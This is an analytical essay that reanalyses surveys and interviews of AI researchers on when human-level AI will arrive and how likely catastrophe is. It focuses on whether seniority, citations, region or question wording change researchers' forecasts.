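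Generation Lab describes the respondents to its *AI Expert Survey* as some of "the most distinguished voices in academia and research". However, it found them through highly ranked departments, which employ both new and long-serving professors. Some respondents probably worked on subjects other than AI, such as databases or networks. The firm records each scholar's title, so it could presumably have compared assistant professors with full professors, but it published only combined results. It paid respondents an honorarium and does not give a response rate.

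Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, wrote a report on the future of AI research. AAAI also surveyed its community on the report's 17 topics, one of which was AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also cites a question about priorities, on which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

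A researcher can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI soon. The 76% would include someone who thinks AGI needs one new idea that a laboratory will probably have by 2030. The group would also include Kristian Kersting, an AAAI fellow who suggested in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025) that computers would take "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence.

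The 76% covers students and professors together, but it implies that most of the non-students doubted that scaling would work. If all 475 people answered, about 361 of them were doubters. Even if all of the 95 or so students were among the doubters, that leaves 266 doubters among the 380 others, or 70%. If no students were, the share among the others was 95%.

It isn't certain that all 475 did answer, because AAAI let people choose their topics. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. On ethics and safety, AAAI reports figures such as 49.38% and 71.88%, which are possible if 160 people answered but not if 475 did. If AGI was also an optional topic, the people who chose it may have had unusually strong opinions, and the limits of 70% and 95% no longer apply.

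Treating academics as representative of experienced researchers is also a problem. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. In that case, a survey of mostly academics would look sceptical even if age and experience had no effect.

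AAAI followed the report with a series of video discussions. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents the first, in which Russell, Holger Hoos and Eric Horvitz discussed AGI. Such a discussion can explain why three senior people hold their views, but it can't be used to update the percentages.

### What wording alone could change

Etzioni's question could have hidden the disagreement between Müller and Bostrom's groups. The 25 years in his survey run out in March 2041. If probabilities rise in a straight line between the points respondents gave, a person with exactly the median views of the TOP100 would see a 36% chance of HLMI by then, and a person with the median views of the AGI group would see a 52% chance. Superintelligence would have to come later still. Combining these figures with each person's chances of superintelligence within two and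 30 years of HLMI gives a probability of superintelligence by 2041 of roughly 7% for the TOP100 person and 20% for the AGI person.

Both would sensibly have ticked "more than 25 years", although the AGI enthusiast is about three times as confident as the highly cited author. So the AAAI fellows who gave that answer may have been no more sceptical than the TOP100 or even the AGI group. The quarter of fellows who answered "never" are harder to explain this way.

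Asking only when AGI will arrive can also hide doubt about whether it will arrive at all. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

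The 2050 date is the same as the TOP100's, but it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Treating the two medians as one person's forecast gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). If AGI does arrive this century, the same experts give a 75% chance that it comes before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Their definition of AGI also requires much more skill than Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, though it leaves out physical work.

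The polls are also not fully independent, because the same eminent people appear repeatedly. Russell answered both Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and Etzioni's, and later sat on AAAI's panel. Etzioni also joined the panel, as did Bart Selman and Tom Dietterich, who had both commented on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

Only the HLMI rows in the table below share a definition. The others can't be ranked by scepticism, because differences in their results could reflect differences in the questions.

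| Poll | Sample | Question | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 voters, from founders of the field to students | Earliest date for simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Not known | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI group, 2012 | 72 participants in AGI conferences | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 65% | Median 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, EETN, 2013 | 26 published Greek researchers | Same | 10% | Median 2050 |
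| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100, 2013 | 29 of the most cited AI authors | Same | 29% | Median 2050 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 41% | 67.5% more than 25 years, 25% never |
| Walsh, AI group, 2017 | 200 conference authors | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Not given | Median 2061 |
| Walsh, robotics group, 2017 | 101 IEEE fellows and conference authors | Same | Not given | Median 2065 |
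| Generation Lab, October 2023 | 216 US computer science professors | Optimism about where we will land with AI | Not given | 72% optimistic |
| AAAI, 2025 | Up to 475 people, about 20% of them students | Will scaling current approaches produce AGI? | Not given | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |

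## Do senior machine learning authors expect human-level AI later?

None of the surveys of conference authors has found a reliable link between seniority and timelines for human-level AI, though they could have missed a moderate one. These surveys allow the comparison because one recent paper at a leading venue is enough for an invitation, so doctoral students and long-serving professors answer the same questions. Most polls of eminent researchers included no junior researchers. The typical respondent to the conference surveys had spent only about five or six years in the field, so they provide little evidence about people who worked through an AI winter.

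### Who took part

In 2016, Grace and colleagues sent a survey invitation to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They offered payment and left the survey's subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to reply. In 2022 they invited a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences, because another team was surveying the other half. In 2023 they contacted authors from six venues, adding ICLR, IJCAI, the AAAI conference and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, which Zhang's team ran mainly in autumn 2019.

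There was also a 2024 survey. AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that those from 2024 "should be out soon". The paper she and her colleagues published three months later, in October 2025, covers only 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Authors invited | Replies | HLMI forecasts | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
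|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21%) | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 (20%) | 289 | 2034 | 2060 | Not reported |
| 2022 | Half of NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 (17%) | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 survey used a less demanding definition of HLMI than the others, and the 259 forecasts for 2016 include any that were unusable.

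The date by which respondents expected a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey's extra venues don't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who hadn't gave dates only about three months apart. Since opinion can shift this fast, the 2023 dates are probably a poor guide to what the same people think in late 2026.

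In 2023, the date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the date for HLMI, as the last two columns show. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Respondents may have become more cautious after considering particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which they did only in the version about labor. The published comparisons by seniority use the HLMI question.

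### How three answers become a forecast

A random half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version).

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a family of curves that climb from 0% towards 100%, and two numbers, called the shape and the scale, determine how each curve climbs. The researchers chose the pair that gave the smallest total of squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 9.35 years fits these answers almost perfectly. The probability of HLMI within *t* years is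 then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t / 9.35

This gives 9% after 10 years, 50% after 25 and 90% after 50. It also gives figures for years the person didn't mention, such as 80% after 40.

Grace and colleagues averaged respondents' probabilities that HLMI would arrive by each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of respondents' individual 50% dates. A few respondents can also shape the early part of the average curve. If two out of ten are certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the other eight give it no chance by then, the average is 20%.

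Averaging can also hide people who think HLMI will never arrive. If a quarter of a group think this and everyone else has the curve above, the group's average reaches 50% only when the others' curve reaches 67% (0.5 / 0.75), which happens after about 32 years instead of 25. Two groups could therefore differ by 25 percentage points in the share answering "never" but by only seven years in the date their average reaches 50%. A quarter of the AAAI fellows answered "never" about superintelligence, so a difference of this size between veterans and newcomers is plausible.

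Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. *Forecasting AI Progress* also fits gamma curves, but builds the group's curve from the median shape and the median scale. When Zhang's team applied this method to the 2016 answers, the 50% date moved from 2061 to 2058 and the 10% date from 2025 to 2032.

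### What the 2016 survey found about seniority

Grace and colleagues tested for a seniority effect with a regression, which estimates how forecasts vary with one characteristic when others stay the same. They measured each forecast as the logarithm of the number of years until the person expected a 50% chance of HLMI. The characteristics were seniority (years since starting a PhD), citations, gender, undergraduate university's region, and question version.

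The coefficient for a one-standard-deviation increase in seniority was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131. Grace and colleagues don't report the standard deviation in years, but their comparison of respondents with non-respondents implies roughly eight.

The forecasts are in logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.097 means multiplying the forecast by e^0.097, or about 1.10. A researcher with one standard deviation more seniority would therefore be expected to give a forecast about 10% longer. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient is 0.097 ± 1.96 × 0.131, or −0.16 to 0.35, which corresponds to multipliers from 0.85 to 1.42. The table applies the same calculation to a person who would otherwise have said 40 years.

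| Difference between respondents | Coefficient (standard error) | New forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more seniority | 0.097 (0.131) | 44 years | 34 to 57 |
| One standard deviation more citations (log scale) | −0.103 (0.133) | 36 years | 28 to 47 |
| Fixed-probabilities version instead of fixed-years | −0.341 (0.168) | 28 years | 20 to 40 |
| Undergraduate degree in Europe instead of Asia | 0.518 (0.215) | 67 years | 44 to 102 |
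| Undergraduate degree in North America instead of Asia | 1.050 (0.208) | 114 years | 76 to 172 |

The seniority result is far from statistically significant. Its p-value is 0.47, which means that if seniority made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero 47% of the time. Grace and colleagues fairly describe seniority and citations as "not predictive" of timelines, but that doesn't mean junior and senior researchers agree. The results are compatible with senior researchers giving forecasts anywhere from six years shorter to 17 years longer. The survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if one standard deviation of seniority lengthened a 40-year forecast to about 58 years.

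Taken at face value, the estimates also suggest that longer-serving researchers expected HLMI later, while highly cited ones expected it sooner. Most people gain citations as their careers go on, so these differences tend to offset each other in senior researchers. Someone one standard deviation above average on both measures would have a predicted forecast of 40 × 1.10 × 0.90, or just under 40 years, almost the same as an average respondent's. Because the two measures are correlated, a regression also can't separate their effects as precisely, which widens both intervals.

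This regression fits a straight line, so it could miss a more complicated pattern. The coefficient could be close to zero if, for example, doctoral students and veterans both expected human-level AI later than mid-career researchers did. Grace and colleagues therefore also divided respondents into four groups by seniority (57, 40, 55 and 48 people, from least to most senior) and drew an average curve for each. They did the same for citations, with groups of 53, 57, 65 and 49. They again saw no sign that either measure predicted timelines, but with about 50 people per group, only a big difference would have stood out.

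### Results from 2019 and 2023

Zhang's team measured seniority by years since finishing an undergraduate degree. In the regression in *Forecasting AI Progress* that includes all the characteristics they considered, the coefficient was −0.070 (standard error 0.087) for seniority and 0.084 (standard error 0.113) for citations. Neither was significant, and both had the opposite sign from 2016, as one would expect from random noise around a small or nonexistent effect.

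The size of the standard errors suggests that these coefficients also measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in seniority. If so, that increase would change a 40-year forecast to about 37 years, with an interval of 31 to 44.

Combining the 2016 and 2019 estimates, weighted by precision (one divided by the square of the standard error), gives a coefficient for seniority of −0.019, with a standard error of 0.072. A 40-year forecast would become 39 years, with an interval of 34 to 45. The same calculation for citations gives 40 years, with an interval of 34 to 48. These results are rough because the surveys counted seniority from different starting points and defined HLMI differently, but they make a large effect of seniority among typical conference authors look unlikely.

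The 2023 survey had about eight times as many respondents as the 2016 one, but its comparisons by seniority included hardly more people, so they aren't a much better test. Grace and colleagues compared 208 people by time in the field, in groups of 65, 36, 48 and 59, and 229 people by citations, in groups of 53, 56, 63 and 57. The equivalent comparisons from 2016 included 200 and 224 people. The 2023 comparison by region included 1,609.

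The seniority groups were probably this small because Grace and colleagues looked up PhD dates and citations by hand for a random sample of 369 respondents. About 62% of all respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast, and 62% of 369 is 228, almost exactly the number in the citation groups.

Grace and colleagues report that neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect on the 2023 forecasts. They don't give a coefficient or an interval for either, so readers can't work out how large an effect would be consistent with the data, although they can for 2016. But the anonymised data are public, and the survey asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI. If the public files include enough of those answers, someone could compare far more than 208 people.

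### Region and wording made a bigger difference

Some other characteristics, such as where respondents studied, had effects large enough to show up even in the small surveys. In 2016, the average curve for people who took their undergraduate degree in Asia reached a 50% chance of human-level AI after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. For China and the United States, the gap was slightly wider, at 28 years and 76 years. Many of the respondents who studied in Asia worked outside it.

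The regional difference was smaller for nearer events. Grace and colleagues found that both groups expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 11 years, but their dates for surgeons were about ten years apart. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents. The 44-year gap in 2016 was with North Americans alone, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the Asian group gave the earlier date both times.

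The question's wording also affected forecasts, even though the two versions are logically equivalent. In 2023, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years for people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years for people who were given years and asked for probabilities. The 2019 survey also found shorter forecasts with fixed probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes them as 57% shorter, but this comes from reading the coefficient of −0.570 directly as a percentage. Converted correctly, the coefficient gives a ratio of e^(−0.570), or 0.57, so the forecasts were 43% shorter.

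The 2019 paper warns that none of its significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of characteristics tested. Its largest regression has 16 predictors. If none had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. The effects of region and wording are more believable than this suggests, because they also appeared in 2016 and 2023.

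Wording is unlikely to create a false gap between junior and senior researchers, since each person received one version of the question at random. But the effect of wording shows that people's forecasts aren't firm. If changing the format can double a large group's forecast, a difference of five or ten years between small groups of junior and senior researchers isn't strong evidence that they disagree.

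Regional differences could create a false gap between senior and junior researchers. Suppose that seniority has no effect, and that people educated in North America expect human-level AI in 74 years on average and people educated in Asia in 30. If 60% of the senior group studied in North America and 40% in Asia, their average would be 56 years. If the proportions were reversed among juniors, theirs would be 48. The seniors' average would be eight or nine years longer only because of where they had studied. The regressions from 2016 and 2019 adjust for region, but the curves for the four seniority groups don't. Comparisons of AAAI fellows with conference authors have the same problem.

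### Why this says little about veterans

Most respondents to these surveys were early in their careers. Respondents in 2016 had started their PhDs 8.6 years earlier on average, and half had worked in their area of AI for six years or less. In 2023, the median time in the respondent's area was five years. A third of the 2019 respondents were still doctoral students.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers, and 67% chose the second. For respondents with short careers, this comparison covered little of AI's history. Someone with six years of experience would have been comparing 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016, when deep learning was already taking off. Someone who started in 1980 would have been comparing 1980 to 1998, which included the whole second AI winter, with 1998 to 2016.

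The regression can't simply be extended to such people. A researcher who began a PhD in 1985 had about 32 years of seniority when Grace and colleagues collected the data in early 2017, roughly three standard deviations above the average. Tripling the 2016 coefficient and its interval turns a 40-year forecast into 53 years, with a range of 25 to 115. Using the combined estimate from 2016 and 2019 instead narrows the range to about 25 to 58 years. Both ranges assume that a trend among people with, say, five to 15 years of experience continues in a straight line to people with more than 30. If living through a winter changed people's views in a way that ordinary experience doesn't, that assumption would fail, and their actual forecasts could fall outside both ranges.

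Dividing respondents into four groups doesn't solve this, because the most senior quarter isn't made up only of winter veterans. Suppose eight of its 48 members in 2016 had started before 1993 and each forecast 80 years, while the other 40 people averaged 40 years. The winter veterans' forecasts would be twice as long as their colleagues', but the group's average would rise only to 47 years. With so few people and such varied forecasts, that increase could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

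The surveys also reached only veterans who were still publishing. They would have missed someone who lost faith in AI in 1990 and moved to databases, or a retired professor who still follows the field closely. The 2023 survey covered more venues and so included more researchers from outside machine learning, but they too needed a paper from the previous year. The veterans who remain may be those who stayed optimistic, or those who joined machine learning late because its recent progress impressed them. In either case, agreement between them and their younger co-authors wouldn't show that the AI winters hadn't affected other veterans' views.

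## Do senior researchers give lower odds of catastrophe?

Researchers who earned their PhDs long ago or have many citations see about as much danger in advanced AI as their colleagues do. People who have spent decades in the same field may see a little less, but the evidence for this is weak. Both results come from a single table in the 2023 conference-author survey.

### The 2023 risk estimates

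Grace and colleagues asked people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2,704 people who answered gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 5% and an average of 9%.

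To compare people of different seniority, Grace and colleagues worked out what share of each group gave "extremely bad" at least 5%:

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
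| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Their conclusion that seniority had "little effect" is a fair reading of the results for citations and PhD dates. The share among people who began a PhD by 2003 is only three percentage points below the share among all respondents, and the share among people with at least 10,000 citations is less than two points below.

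Worry doesn't even fall steadily as citations rise. People with at least 100 citations were more likely than respondents in general to give 5% or more, so people with fewer than 100 should have been less likely. If 60% of respondents had at least 100 citations, for example, the share among the rest would be about 51%. The least cited researchers would then be less worried than the most cited, with the greatest worry somewhere in between. (This assumes that Grace and colleagues had citation counts for a representative set of respondents.)

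Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll also gives little reason to think that eminent people see less danger. The most cited authors gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, close to the 9% average for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023, but the group was small and was asked about a less demanding version of HLMI.

The exception is years in the current field, where the share falls from 54.4% at five years to 51.4% at ten and 48.0% at 20. These figures are also lower than those for people who began a PhD equally long ago. Among people who began a PhD by 2003, at least 20 years before the survey, the share was 54.7%, about seven points higher than among people with 20 years in their current field. The gap is also about seven points at ten years, and four points at five years.

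Career changes could explain this, since some people with old PhDs have spent few years in their current field. If they moved because recent progress impressed them, they may also take its dangers more seriously. Suppose half of those who began PhDs by 2003 had stayed in one field, and 48% of that half gave catastrophe odds of at least 5%. About 61% of the other half would have to do the same to produce the published figure. But the data on years in field may also cover a different set of respondents, who happened to be less worried at every level of experience.

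### Is the decline with experience real?

The three rows for years in the field overlap, so the steady trend they appear to show may be misleading. Everyone with 20 years of experience also counts towards the ten-year and five-year rows, and an unusually low result among them lowers all three.

Suppose 100 people had at least five years in their field, including 50 with at least ten years and 25 veterans with at least 20. If 12 of the veterans and 56% of everyone else gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, the three rows would be 54%, 52% and 48%. That is almost the published pattern, even though only the veterans differ from the rest. If two more veterans had given at least 5%, all three rows would be 56% and the trend would vanish. These group sizes are invented, and Grace and colleagues don't report the real ones.

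They don't print confidence intervals either, but it is possible to work out how many people a reliable comparison would need. Suppose the true shares are 58% among newcomers and 48% among veterans. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.48 × 0.52) / (0.58 − 0.48)²

or about 390. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller differences need far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To distinguish 54.4% from 48.0% in two separate groups would take about 950 people in each.

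Fewer veterans would be needed if the other group were very large. With 2,500 less experienced people in that group, about 210 veterans would be enough to detect the ten-point difference. That is 8% of the people who answered the question, so the survey may have included enough veterans if Grace and colleagues knew everyone's years in the field.

The survey may have had data on time in field for far fewer people. Its comparison of HLMI timelines by time in field included only 208 people. Including those who gave no usable forecast, it probably had this data for about 340. If the risk table used the same data, and a tenth of those people had at least 20 years in their field, the 48.0% would describe about 34 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 65%. The survey would then have had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference.

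A smaller sample would also make 57.8% the wrong baseline. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half of all respondents should be in the five-year row. If 57.8% is the right overall figure, the share among people with less than five years' experience must be about 61%, 13 points above the veterans. But if the people with known experience were less worried than respondents in general, and their overall share was 54.4%, newcomers would be only about six points above the veterans, and the apparent effect of experience would be about half as large.

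The 5% cut-off is also a problem because many respondents gave exactly that answer. The median was 5%, so no more than half of respondents gave a higher figure. Since 57.8% gave 5% or more, at least 7.8% must have answered exactly 5%. If those people had answered 4% instead, the overall share would have dropped to 50% or less. Most of the ten-point gap between veterans and respondents in general could therefore come from a tiny difference in how much danger they see. The difference could also be large, since the table groups answers of 5% with answers of 60%.

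Even if the gap is real, it is no bigger than some changes in opinion among AI researchers as a whole. The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, in surveys taken 14 months apart.

Where people studied could also explain some of the gap. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction, the median answer was 10% among people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia and 5% among those who did it in Europe or North America. The seniority table doesn't adjust for region, so veterans would look less worried if a smaller share of them had studied in Asia.

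So "little effect" is a reasonable summary of the estimates, but it could suggest that the survey ruled out a moderate effect. The published figures are consistent with anything from no difference between newcomers and veterans to a ten-point one.

### Prior thought about the subject

Risk estimates seem to be more closely related to how much people had already thought about advanced AI than to their seniority. Survey respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the five answer options, which ranged from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine").

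Each respondent also received one of three questions about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. But the median for "extremely bad" differs little with seniority. The group with at least 20 years in their field is the only one in the table whose median must be below 5%, because fewer than half of them answered 5% or more. Their median could still be as high as 4%.

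This comparison is rough because the two results come from different questions. On the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less. Wording also mattered about as much as prior thought. The median was 5% for the question about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10% for the one about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The averages were 16.2% and 19.4%. The figures for the second question should be no higher than those for the first, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such a disaster.

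It also isn't clear that thinking about the subject makes people more worried. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about it a lot because they are already concerned. Senior researchers have had longer to consider the question, which might raise their estimates, while memories of failed predictions might lower them. These effects could cancel out, and comparing one characteristic at a time wouldn't reveal either.

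Another table from the survey makes prior thought appear to have a very large effect. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little or very little. These figures conflict with the medians, because a group in which 71% of people give more than 10% can't have a median of 5%.

The figures for "extremely good" outcomes conflict in the same way. Supposedly only 41% of those who had thought more gave this outcome a probability above 10%, yet their median was 15%.

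The survey's totals suggest that the 71% is the mistake:

- The group that had thought more contained 1,113 people, and 71% of them is about 790.
- The group that had thought less contained 621 people, and 34% of them is about 211.
- Together that makes about 1,000 people who gave "extremely bad" more than 10%.
- Among all 2,704 respondents, only about 1,020 gave it 10% or more.

That would leave about 20 people, or 2%, among the roughly 970 who had thought a moderate amount. The share is very unlikely to be 34% among people who had thought little, 2% among those who had thought a moderate amount and 71% among those who had thought a lot. The mistake goes back at least to the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, which includes both tables. The *FAQ* describes the estimates of people who had thought more as "similar and somewhat higher", which fits medians of 9% and 5% much better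 than shares of 71% and 34%.

Grace and colleagues published no comparison by seniority for the direct questions about extinction or the questions about priorities. Among all respondents, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. The published results don't show whether senior researchers agreed, so they can't show whether long experience makes people doubt that the danger needs work now.

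### Language researchers

In May and June 2022, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its results cover 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all the researchers who met that requirement.

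The respondents had more experience than those in the surveys of machine learning conferences. Faculty and senior managers made up 41% of them, and students 35%. A fifth had published their first NLP research before 2009, the earliest in 1985. Michael and colleagues had sought out senior people by personally inviting authors with at least eight recent papers.

Michael and colleagues asked whether AI systems' decisions could plausibly lead to a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. The share was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field. The researchers single out these two groups when discussing the question but don't mention any career stage.

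The survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between career stages. It had about 134 faculty members and senior managers and about 114 students. With groups this size, their shares would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ten-point difference that the 2023 table suggests would probably not have been statistically significant here.

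Gender could also distort such a comparison, if women made up a smaller share of the professors than of the students.

The 36% can't be compared directly with the 57.8% from the 2023 survey. Someone who expects HLMI in 2150 and sees a 10% chance that it will turn out extremely badly would count among the 57.8%, but could reasonably disagree that AI might cause a catastrophe this century. People may also differ on whether a 5% chance makes something "plausible". Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose how to design and train the systems, what data to use and where to use them.

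The survey also asked about a future "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half from their peak. Thirty percent of respondents expected one within ten years, though only 7% agreed without reservation, and 62% expected one within 30 years. These respondents didn't necessarily expect the technology to fail. Michael and colleagues note that they may have expected a few rich companies to take over the research, or NLP to stop being a separate field.

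Michael and colleagues recorded the year of each person's first NLP publication, so comparing those answers between early and late starters could provide an unusually direct test of whether experience of a past AI winter makes people expect another. But the earliest first publication was in 1985, so few respondents could have been publishing on language during the second winter, and none during the first.

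### Larger surveys and expert panels

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is large enough to detect a moderate difference between career stages. According to AI Impacts, it was 53% larger than the 2023 conference-author survey, which implies about 4,250 respondents. If a tenth of them had at least 20 years of experience, that group would include about 425 people, more than the 390 needed to distinguish 58% from 48%.

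AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, and reports that O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it isn't neutral, but these concerns are serious if accurate. With so few replies, a clear difference between junior and senior respondents might only reflect which senior people chose to answer.

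The 2026 AGI forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel can't show whether senior AI scientists see more or less danger than junior ones. The forecasts cover when AGI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be, and a single median combines AI scientists' answers with those of other panelists.

An earlier study from the institute, led by Ezra Karger, compared estimates of the danger by speciality rather than seniority. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, AI experts in 2022 gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events.

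The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', although the 95% confidence interval for the experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%. The gap can't be attributed to seniority, because the two groups differed in their knowledge of AI and their forecasting skill, and the published medians don't separate junior AI experts from senior ones.

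## What do interviews show about the reasons researchers give?

In interviews, AI researchers who doubt that AGI is near or dangerous mostly cite the limits of current technology and the ways people would keep control of AI. Some also mention decades of unfulfilled promises, but the published findings don't show how many do, or whether they tend to be senior.

Interviews are good at revealing reasons, because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions and people can explain how one belief depends on another. They are much worse at measuring how common a reason is, because people may not think to mention every reason they agree with. If ten people out of 100 bring up the AI winters unprompted, another 40 might agree, if asked, that the winters are a reason for caution.

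### Vael Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates randomly selected 92 of them from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the other five were outside recommendations. Gates (2022) said in a talk that they cold-emailed authors and spoke to them over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, and Gates paid the interviewees, but few people replied, so those interviewed weren't a random sample. Gates sought out the five recommended researchers because their opinions on safety seemed particularly useful. They were generally more senior than the others, which could slightly distort comparisons by seniority.

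Gates (2022), in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, opened with a "softball section" about the interviewee's work and motivation. The interviews next covered the benefits and risks of AI and what the world might look like at least 50 years into the future. Gates then asked whether and when AGI would arrive, presented two arguments that it could be dangerous, and asked some interviewees whether they would work on the problem.

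When asking about AGI, Gates described the progress since 2012, when deep learning took off, and suggested that more investment and better hardware might eventually lead to systems able to replace all current human jobs. They acknowledged that the field might first need a new approach. Starting the history in 2012 gave researchers a reason to expect further progress and didn't remind them of earlier booms that had ended, so these interviews may understate how much the AI winters matter to them.

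A colleague then read the transcripts and tagged common responses, with some help and corrections from Gates. Nobody checked all the tags, and one person could receive contradictory ones. The table lists only one answer on AGI per person. Anyone who ever gave a very wide range of dates is in the row for wide ranges, and anyone else who gave several answers is in the row for the soonest one.

| When AGI will arrive | People |
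|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| In 50–200 years | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 9 |
| Very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No clear answer | 4 |

Of Gates's interviewees, who were mostly early in their careers, 21 (22%) answered only "never", close to the 25% among the AAAI fellows in 2016. The fellows were asked six years earlier and about superintelligence, a higher bar, and both differences should have made "never" more common among them. So the comparison gives no sign that the fellows were unusually sceptical.

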